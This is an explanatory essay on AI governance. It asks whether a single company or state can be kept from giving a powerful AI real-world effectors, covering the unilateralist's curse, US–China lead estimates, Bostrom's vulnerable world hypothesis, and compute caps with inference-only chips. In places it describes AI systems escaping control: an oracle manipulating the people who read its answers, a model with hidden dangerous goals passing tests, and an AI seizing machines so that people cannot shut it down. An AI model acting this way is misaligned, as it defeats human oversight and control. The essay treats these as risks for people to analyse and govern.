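# Can one actor be stopped from connecting a powerful AI to the real world?

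## What it means to connect an AI to the world, and why one actor can be enough

AI developers decide how capable to make a system and what to give it access to. A model that only produces text changes nothing until a person reads the text and acts on it. A model with internet access, a payment account, laboratory equipment or a weapon can change things while nobody is watching. An *effector* is any channel through which an AI's output changes the world without a person carrying it out. *Connecting* an AI means giving it effectors, either in a product for customers or inside the developer's own operations.

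If a very capable AI system has faulty goals, or an owner with bad ones, it would do most of its damage through effectors, the means by which it acts on the world, and the world would be much safer if nobody connected it to them. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can prevent the connection. Some think that one company or state will always connect its system to gain an advantage, and that its rivals will then rush to follow. Others would prevent this with controlled computer chips and a verified agreement, with threats between states, or with national law.

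### Degrees of connection

At the lowest level of connection, the model only answers questions, as when a chemist asks about a reaction and reads the reply. At a slightly higher level, people routinely carry out what the model suggests. An engineer pastes in the code it wrote, or a manager approves the orders it drafted. The model still can't act directly, because a person performs every action, but that person provides little protection if they paste in five hundred lines of code without reading them.

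A model that uses tools in a session opens web pages, edits files or runs commands itself, for a user who set the task and can usually stop it. The most connected kind of model runs for days with its own credentials, meaning passwords, access keys or spending authority that belong to the system and remain valid after a user's session ends. It may start tasks without a new request, and people may not read its log until later.

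*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chatbots from agents by how they cause harm. A chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote. An *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal with little human involvement, can do harm directly, such as by breaking into a website.

How closely people supervise an AI is separate from how much of the world it can reach. Staufer and colleagues use a scale of autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to L5, where the user only watches. The software company HubSpot's Breeze agents can run at L5 once a change in a database triggers them, but they act mainly on a firm's internal databases and tools. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, is about as autonomous, at L4 to L5, but it acts on the open web,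 so it can do far more to people outside the firm that uses it.

### The box, and the people who would not use one

An old proposal is to stay at the low end. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished an *oracle*, which only answers questions, from a *genie*, which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a *sovereign*, which pursues long-range goals on its own. Developers could keep an oracle in a "box", a machine with no network connection and no robot arms. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper, had already examined oracles as a safety measure and concluded that even this narrow approach raises considerable difficulties.

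Bostrom saw several weaknesses in the oracle approach. People can act on an oracle's answers, and a persuasive enough system might talk them into doing something foolish. An oracle could also write out the plan, or even the source code, for a genie. Isolating the oracle completely would prevent these problems but make it useless.

A more important objection here applies even if the box holds perfectly. A developer that confines its own AI gets no protection from a rival's unconfined one, and the rival has a reason to leave its system unconfined. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that human supervision takes labour and can be prohibitively slow. These burdens could be small compared with the catastrophe they avert and still be large enough that well-supervised AIs lose out to more autonomous ones. Boxing one's own AI does not stop a *defector*, an actor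 that takes a step the others are refraining from, whether or not a formal agreement forbids it.

### Agents as ordinary products

AI in general is already connected to the real world. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents that the public could use at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be able to write to a computer, choose its own tools and reliably make at least three tool calls without help. Twenty-four of them came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Some of the business products start work when an email arrives and finish without human involvement. Two of the five browser agents give the user no easy way to step in before the task ends.

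The documented safeguards are patchy. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, and four that run autonomously with no documented stop option. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in. They relied on public documents and did not test the agents, so safeguards may exist where entries are blank. They also left out limited pre-releases and products that companies use only internally, where a developer's most capable system would probably appear first.

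So the question is who connects a system above some level of danger. An agent that books the wrong flight does little harm, but one that can break into well-defended networks could do serious harm with the same browser and the same kind of login. This makes a rule hard to write, because the two agents may have identical tools and differ only in capability.

### Three places to stop it

A government, or a group of companies acting together, could intervene at the chips, at training or at the connection itself.

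The supply of chips is the earliest point of control. An actor without enough specialised processors cannot build or run a very capable model, so later controls would not be needed. Chips are also physical goods that inspectors can count, which makes restrictions easier to enforce. But inspectors cannot tell from a chip what its buyer will do with it, and restricting chips affects harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

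Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters. A rule at this stage could forbid training models above some size or expected capability while still allowing smaller ones. Whoever enforces it must know what a data centre is computing and judge how dangerous a model will be before the model exists to be tested.

A rule about connection asks the developer to give up the least, because it can keep its model and go on asking it questions. The rule is also probably the hardest to police, because connecting a system can take no more than issuing a password. HubSpot's customers set up an agent by filling in a template. Twenty of the 30 indexed agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into models, so a tool built for one agent will often work with another.

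The model's supplier and the owner of the system it connects to can sometimes block a connection. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and the three companies behind those could refuse service to a customer who connected them to something dangerous. They could not do this with an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run. The owner of the bank, website or laboratory at the other end can refuse an agent only after recognising it. Of the 30 agents in the index, only seven publish stable identifiers, six imitate an ordinary Chrome browser, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so that a website can check where they came from. None of this helps when an agent reaches a system without anyone's permission.

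No outside model supplier or equipment operator constrains a developer that connects its own model to its own equipment. By that stage the developer already has the dangerous system, and only its own restraint or an insider who is able to object can stop it.

### Why an actor would do it

AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI safety, argues in an introduction to AI governance that a single actor with good intentions may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most decision makers choose well.

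An actor might connect a powerful AI to the world because it misjudges the danger, which is easy to do when the arguments are complex and theoretical and concern a catastrophe that has never happened. Another actor may see the danger clearly and want the competitive advantage anyway. AI Safety Fundamentals describes two such competitive pressures. If the first to deploy takes everything, those who are behind have little to lose by cutting corners. An actor that deploys first also gets the full benefit while bearing only a small fraction of the risk it adds for the world. The remaining motive is malice, as with an actor who wants a weapon that kills many people.

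The motives call for different remedies. Better evidence about danger helps prevent misjudgement, and a credible promise to share the gains weakens the incentive to be first. Neither works against a malicious actor, so the remaining options are to deny it the means or threaten it with consequences. In practice the motives overlap, because a company that stands to gain a great deal from connecting its system will find it easier to believe the system is safe.

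### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the problem would remain even if every actor meant well. When each of many actors can take a harmful step alone, the step happens if the most optimistic of them misjudges it, even if the rest judge it correctly. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and reportedly thought that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't.

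The model behind the argument is short. Suppose the step is bad on balance, so that its true value *V* to everyone is below zero. Each actor estimates *V* with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate comes out above zero. Let *p* be the chance that one actor's error is large enough for that. The actor then refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, all *n* actors refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one of them acts is

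1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* = 5%, the chance that at least one of five actors acts is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With twenty actors, it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

| Chance that each actor misjudges | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |

The 5% was chosen to make the sum easy and is not a measurement of real AI developers. Still, by the same formula, keeping the total risk to 5% with twenty actors would mean that each could misjudge only about one time in 400.

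The value of *p* depends on how bad the step is compared with the usual size of the errors. Bostrom and colleagues assume the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At *V* = −1, each actor goes wrong about 16% of the time, and with four actors, the chance that at least one does is about one half. A *p* of 5% corresponds to a *V* of about −1.6. Hardly anyone misjudges an obviously terrible step, so the curse matters mainly for steps that are bad but arguable. Connecting a powerful AI looks like one of these, because the possible harm is enormous but informed people disagree greatly about how likely it is.

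### What changes the figure

The most questionable assumption here is independence, which means that one actor's mistake tells you nothing about whether the others have made one too. Real developers read the same papers and may run similar tests, so they will share some errors. If their errors were identical, either all of them would misjudge the step or none would, and the chance that anyone acts would stay at 5% however many there were. That is better than the 64% under independence, but when they are wrong, nobody is left to object. Real developers presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

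Actors who pool what they know reduce the risk far more than actors who merely share the same mistakes. Suppose each of five actors has a 5% chance of wrongly taking a step, and their errors are independent. If they pooled their estimates and acted only on the average, the chance of wrongly taking it would drop to around 0.01%, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect this to be easy, because the actors may not know who the others are, the information may be dangerous to spread, and people who have seen all the same facts often still disagree. For competing AI companies, the commercial value of their test results is a further obstacle.

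An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. The method comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize, so a sensible bidder bids less than their estimate. An actor about to take a step that everyone else has declined should likewise ask what the step is worth *given that* its own estimate is the highest. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, four actors should each go ahead only if they estimate the step's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. For the 5% step, that rule would cut the chance of a mistake by any of the four from 19% to under 2%.

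*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later reply, emphasizes that the formula describes agents who fail to make the correction, a condition retellings usually leave out. This is right in theory. How reassuring it is depends on whether a company that has spent heavily on a system would become less optimistic about it because its competitors are holding back, since the company might as easily conclude that they are timid.

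The remaining option is to take the decision away from the individual actor. If each of five actors has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad step and they abide by a majority vote, at least three must be wrong at once, and the chance of taking the step falls to about 0.1%. If everyone must consent, it falls to roughly one in three million. But requiring consent gives each actor a veto, and Bostrom and colleagues show that the curse then works in reverse, because one mistaken actor can block a good step. If each actor has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a good step is bad, five actors with vetoes will block it 23% of the time, and twenty will block it 64% of the time. People who expect great benefits from connected AI can therefore fairly object to requiring everyone's consent.

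All these arrangements work only if the actors comply. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project when one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. Deferring to the law has a similar weakness across borders, since the country most optimistic about the step is the most likely to permit it. The companies in each country may all obey the law, but the unilateralist's curse then applies to governments instead.

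Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse is much of a curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting alone, among them Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to treat a missile warning as real. Petrov is an odd example, because he refrained from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that lone successes may be easier to remember than lone failures, and that unilateral action may have done good on balance because earlier societies discouraged it so strongly. With AI, the pressure seems to favor acting alone, because a developer that connects its system early can expect customers and revenue.

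### Damage and haste

In the model of the curse, the step has the same value whoever takes it, and no actor responds to what another has done. This limitation matters a great deal for AI because real competitors watch each other, so a defection can do harm in two ways.

An actor that connects a powerful AI to the world can cause harm in two ways. The system itself can do damage, for example by breaking into networks or helping someone build a weapon. The actor can also push everybody else to rush. According to AI Safety Fundamentals, an actor that expects a rival to deploy unsafely has a reason to cut corners and deploy first, even if it fully understands the risk, because it may believe that its own system would be less dangerous. The rival sees this and cuts more corners in turn. This rush can begin whether or not deploying unsafely actually benefits anyone, because the actors only need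 to fear that somebody will do it.

One harm can occur without the other. A careful company might connect a system that never hurts anyone, make a great deal of money, and so draw in four less careful competitors whose systems are worse. People can also start to rush before anyone has connected a system. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a chain reaction might yield a bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on one, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

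## The view that somebody will do it whatever the others decide

Many people think agreeing to hold back is a waste of effort, because somebody will connect a powerful AI to the real world whatever the others decide. Their case rests on the unilateralist's curse and on the fact that whoever goes ahead keeps the gain while everyone shares the harm.

### Why restraint might be hopeless

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions under which restraint collapses. There are several independent actors, each can take a step that harms the rest, and taking it benefits that actor whatever the others do. Everybody would be better off if nobody took the step, but nobody can enforce that. Cooperation sometimes survives when the same actors deal with each other repeatedly, because they can punish cheating later. This requires them to be patient, expect to keep meeting, and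 see what the others are doing. Dasdan argues that AI developers don't meet these requirements, and that AI will be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons were.

Dasdan's evidence includes the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. The comparison is weak because the two countries were already at war. The argument also depends heavily on the condition that an actor benefits from taking the step whatever the others do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that this condition doesn't hold for AI once the chance of catastrophe is high enough.

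The same essay quotes two writers who think speed makes the problem worse. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see that a few months' lead could decide which of them dominates the world. Each would fear that the other was about to break out of the agreement, which would be easy to do. He said climate treaties had gone badly even though they were a much easier problem.

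In 2026, Hunter Ash compared AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and never use them, so two armed rivals can deter each other for decades. If safety researchers are right about advanced AI, Ash says, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." In that case, a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds a system that works as intended.

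Somebody will not necessarily connect a dangerous AI to the real world, because a developer can in principle build one and leave it unconnected. But connecting it may take only a password, so a rival who knows about the system has little reason to relax. A missile in its silo can also be launched quickly, and the Cold War powers tolerated that because each could still retaliate after an attack. It is much less clear what retaliation would mean in the case of AI.

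Software is also easy to copy and hide. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 essay, argues that it is already too late to keep AI hacking tools out of circulation. The writer Sebastian Mallaby had proposed an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly to stop the spread of hacking systems built on open-weight models. The essay replies that Chinese hackers have already used such a system against Taiwanese government websites, and that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since that treaty. It concludes that "no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools" in the hope that somebody else would punish an attacker.

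The attack on Taiwan is good evidence that a useful hacking model has escaped control. It is weaker evidence about the most capable systems, which far fewer actors can build. Governments could fail completely to control useful hacking models and still have some success controlling the most capable systems.

Donald Trump, who leads the country that is ahead, has also said he won't stop. After a summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The two governments did agree to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. Trump said that America was well ahead of China and that he intended to keep it there, but he didn't say that restraint was impossible.

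If the strongest actor refuses to stop, somebody will go ahead, partly because of that refusal. A prediction that somebody will break an agreement is weak evidence against making one when it comes from an actor who plans to break it.

People who call a pause impossible often also think it would be bad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the first reason to be about a pause that China doesn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. That is a fair request, because someone who opposes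 even a universal pause would not change their mind on learning that it was enforceable.

### Stay ahead and spend the lead on safety

If somebody is certain to build and connect the most powerful system, it should be somebody careful. The careful actor would get ahead of its rivals, then use its lead to go slowly through the dangerous part. Aschenbrenner drew this conclusion in 2024 and wanted the United States to have a large enough lead that it could give up some of it for safety.

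Anthropic now argues for something similar. Its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. According to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, the company urged tighter export controls in July and said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further.

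The American government has mostly adopted the stay-ahead half of this policy. Its AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". The Free Beacon reports that Trump moved over the summer towards limiting the release of models with strong hacking abilities. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he has dismissed calls for regulation and that legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Until then, the companies will largely decide whether to use up any of the lead.

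### How long the lead is

Trump said in September that the United States leads China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people say two years. Amodei gave a smaller estimate in November, writing that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports.

The measurements are closer to Amodei's estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capability index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American models by seven months on average since 2023. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months, and quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying six to nine. But Epoch AI dates a model by its public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months.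 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to account for this.

| Who | US lead over China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 12 to 18 months, perhaps 24 | No measurement given |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Statement in his essay |
| Sacks | 6 to 9 months | Public statement |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Test scores and public release dates |
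| 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months | Scores on dozens of tests |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | Epoch AI's average plus 2 months for unreleased models |

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The measured figures are for the backward-looking gap, but a leader deciding whether to slow down needs the forward-looking one. That gap has to be forecast, and it depends on chips, talent and how much the follower learns from the leader.

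The last of these, distillation, could help a leader that slows down. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk cites an estimate that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets Chinese companies close about half of that gap. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. Slowing development itself would shrink the American lead, though ChinaTalk thinks it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

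I trust the direction of this argument more than the numbers, because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop its developer from connecting it in-house.

A company that slows down alone can't rely on the national lead over China, because it has American rivals too. Amodei also wrote that the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

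The delay is still evidence that a leading developer will give up some time for safety. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the same month on a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. If so, Anthropic is still moving much faster than it used to, even with a six-week delay.

Some precautions barely reduce the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the best-known American safety bills require things like publishing the document that sets out what a model may and may not do. Such rules hardly slow anyone down, but they also don't prevent a dangerous connection.

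A more serious problem is that nobody has said how long a lead would be enough to start slowing down. Qian asked people in Washington, and none of them had a clear answer. Sacks treats a short lead as a reason to hurry, because "every month counts", while Trump treats a long one as something to protect. If both count against slowing down, no lead will ever be a reason to do it. A government that meant to follow this policy would have to say in advance how long a lead it needs.

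It's also unclear what the lead would achieve. The Lowy Institute doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it could not keep one on the bomb. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions whether a short window will settle the contest, and notes that Amodei had forecast transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 before Anthropic's paper moved the date to 2028. Unless the leader can stop everyone behind it, a careless follower will eventually have an equally dangerous system to connect, and the outcome will then depend on how the leader used the time.

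### Use the time to build defences

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for prioritizing resilience. They doubt that governments can keep capable AI away from everyone who might misuse it, so they want society to be able to absorb attacks and accidents, limit the damage and recover. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave a good deal of time to prepare.

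Others have a much shorter period in mind. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised national security concerns this year, within months of its appearance. During those months, defenders with access to Mythos can use it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Amodei likewise counts AI systems among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or malicious AI. The Free Beacon, which opposes a pause, also wants Americans to stay ahead in finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

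In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls the general principle *differential technological development*. Society should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. This can work even if somebody will eventually invent everything, because the order of invention still matters.

Software is a favourable case because a programmer can write a repair once and send it to everyone, and a victim can often restore a damaged system from a backup. Even so, while seven months is plenty of time to publish a repair, it may not be enough for every hospital and water company to install it.

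Defence does much worse when a single failure is fatal. If a defence stops 99% of attacks and attackers make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A country can tolerate that risk if a successful attack would shut down a bank for a week, but not if it would release a pathogen that kills billions. Bostrom compares two weapons that each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably not last more than a few years if it were such a pathogen.

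Resilience also depends on surviving mistakes for long enough to learn from them. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of six megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because a form of lithium they had ignored contributed to the explosion. They could correct that error afterwards. In 1942 Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and an error in the calculations about that risk would have left nobody to correct it. An AI that breaks into a company's network is more like the Castle Bravo error, while one that takes control of enough machines that people can't shut it down is more like igniting the atmosphere.

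### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*.

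In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, and the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

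He describes four types of vulnerability. His examples come mostly from other technologies, but connecting an AI could fit any of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | A possible AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated actors would miss | A physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | A system passes every test, and its developer connects it without knowing that it has dangerous goals |
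| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Anyone can run an open-weight model that designs pathogens |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike leaves the attacker safe | Rival states connect risky systems to their weapons to get ahead |
| 2b | Many actors each do slight damage that adds up | Global warming is several times worse | Thousands of firms each hand a little more control to AI systems |

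More careful testing could prevent a Type 0 disaster, but it does little about a Type 2a one, where the actors may already know the risk. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed another ten years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. AI developers who fear a careless rival face the same choice.

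Bostrom and the Free Beacon agree that, as things stand, somebody will do it. The Free Beacon concludes from this that trying to restrain people is futile, while Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, restraint has to become far stronger than any that exists now.

He considers four ways to achieve this: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks the first two offer limited protection. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation, for example, might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because for many weapons the remaining half would be more than enough. That leaves preventive policing to stop individuals and global governance to stop states.

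Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far the policing might go. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI examines the recordings in real time. When it flags something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global economic output.

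The obvious objection is that whoever runs such a system could abuse it. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out in 2018 that universal surveillance would not prevent selective enforcement or laws against legitimate conduct. The economist Robin Hanson worried that stronger global governance would create a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, similarly criticizes Amodei's much milder proposals, objecting that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch.

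Bostrom acknowledges that his paper says almost nothing about these downsides, and that a full evaluation would have to include them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. This uncertainty makes the downsides hard to justify politically. In some scenarios the surveillance would have to exist before the dangerous invention does, so people would give up their privacy without having seen the danger. And a long run of harmless inventions would not refute the hypothesis, because a dangerous one could still come later.

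Surveillance is also poorly suited to AI. A camera worn around the neck might catch somebody building a weapon in a kitchen, but it can't restrain the government that owns the cameras. Bostrom makes the same point about Type 2a vulnerabilities, saying that addressing them requires agreement between states as well as control within them.

A narrower approach is to restrict access to the materials. Bostrom thinks this works well against some threats but fails when the materials are as easy to get as glass and batteries. Nuclear weapons turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. The nearest equivalent for the most capable AI systems is the specialised chips used to train and run them.

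## The view that controlled chips and a verified agreement can stop it

A few companies make the machines and materials that every advanced AI chip depends on. Some researchers think governments could use this to prevent anyone from building a more dangerous AI, if the United States and China both agreed and each could check that the other was complying.

*We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts with hardware because a chip factory is much harder to hide than code or a leaked model.

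### Where the chips come from

Training the most capable models takes an enormous number of chips. They split each step of the calculation and must all share their results before the next step can begin. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs tens of thousands of chips that communicate as one system, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

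Making such a chip requires a lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon with light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article that Mint carried in English. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places.

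TSMC in Taiwan is the leading manufacturer of AI chips, while its Chinese competitor SMIC has to use older lithography machines. PauseAI's *Building the pause button* puts SMIC about three years behind and says many of its chips are faulty. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to AI development, but Fithian similarly says that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs other components from abroad. Manufacturing capacity limits the supply of older AI chips too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Nvidia's H200 uses the same limited capacity as newer chips.

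AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which moves data to the processor very quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of this memory and about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. They used only about 12% of the advanced processors. So a limit on this memory or packaging would mostly affect AI, while a limit on advanced processors would also affect many products unrelated to AI.

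Memory may not remain a bottleneck for long. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind, with the Chinese company CXMT now shipping the equivalent of what SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. That two-year gap is short compared with a halt meant to last ten years or more.

### A cap on training

In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

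Supporters of this view would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They would therefore limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use and how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites.

| What is limited | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring |
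| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| A group of connected chips | Above the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared, monitored sites |

The ban starts well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the draft would allow, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 operations by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because training methods keep improving, so the same number of operations will produce a more capable model later.

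The chip limit makes the training limit harder to break. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a realistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A hobbyist could keep a few chips at home but could do little with them that the agreement forbids.

Governments would have 120 days to find every larger group of chips, put it in a declared site and register it. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely. For a training run between the two limits, the developer would show inspectors its code and data, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, because such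 methods would let people do more each year with unmonitored chips.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which both have to consent. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project. Countries that didn't join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The halt would continue until researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in *alignment*, which means making an AI's goals match what people intend. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

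### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a *hardwired pause*. They include Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. During the pause, which would last about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make *inference-only chips*, built only to run finished models, as when a model answers a question.

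Most AI chips today can be used for both inference and training. Inference passes data through a model's parameters without changing them, while training also requires the chip to calculate how each parameter should change and update it. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. Holliday told Nautilus that even somebody with a lot of these chips couldn't efficiently train a successor to Astra. The same limit would apply whether a person or an AI was trying.

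A chip designed only for inference could still do that job well. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, point out that generating text takes little arithmetic and a great deal of memory, while ordinary AI chips offer the reverse. An inference-only chip could leave out expensive hardware that its buyers hardly use.

The most restrictive design builds the parameters of one model into the chip. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* describes a demonstration chip from the American company Taalas that produces almost 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with hundreds on ordinary chips. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) presents a similar design by Chinese researchers, intended to save energy. The Taalas chip runs a model with only eight billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of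 how well this would work for a frontier model. These chips sell poorly while a better model appears every few months. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to make them more attractive, because models would change more slowly.

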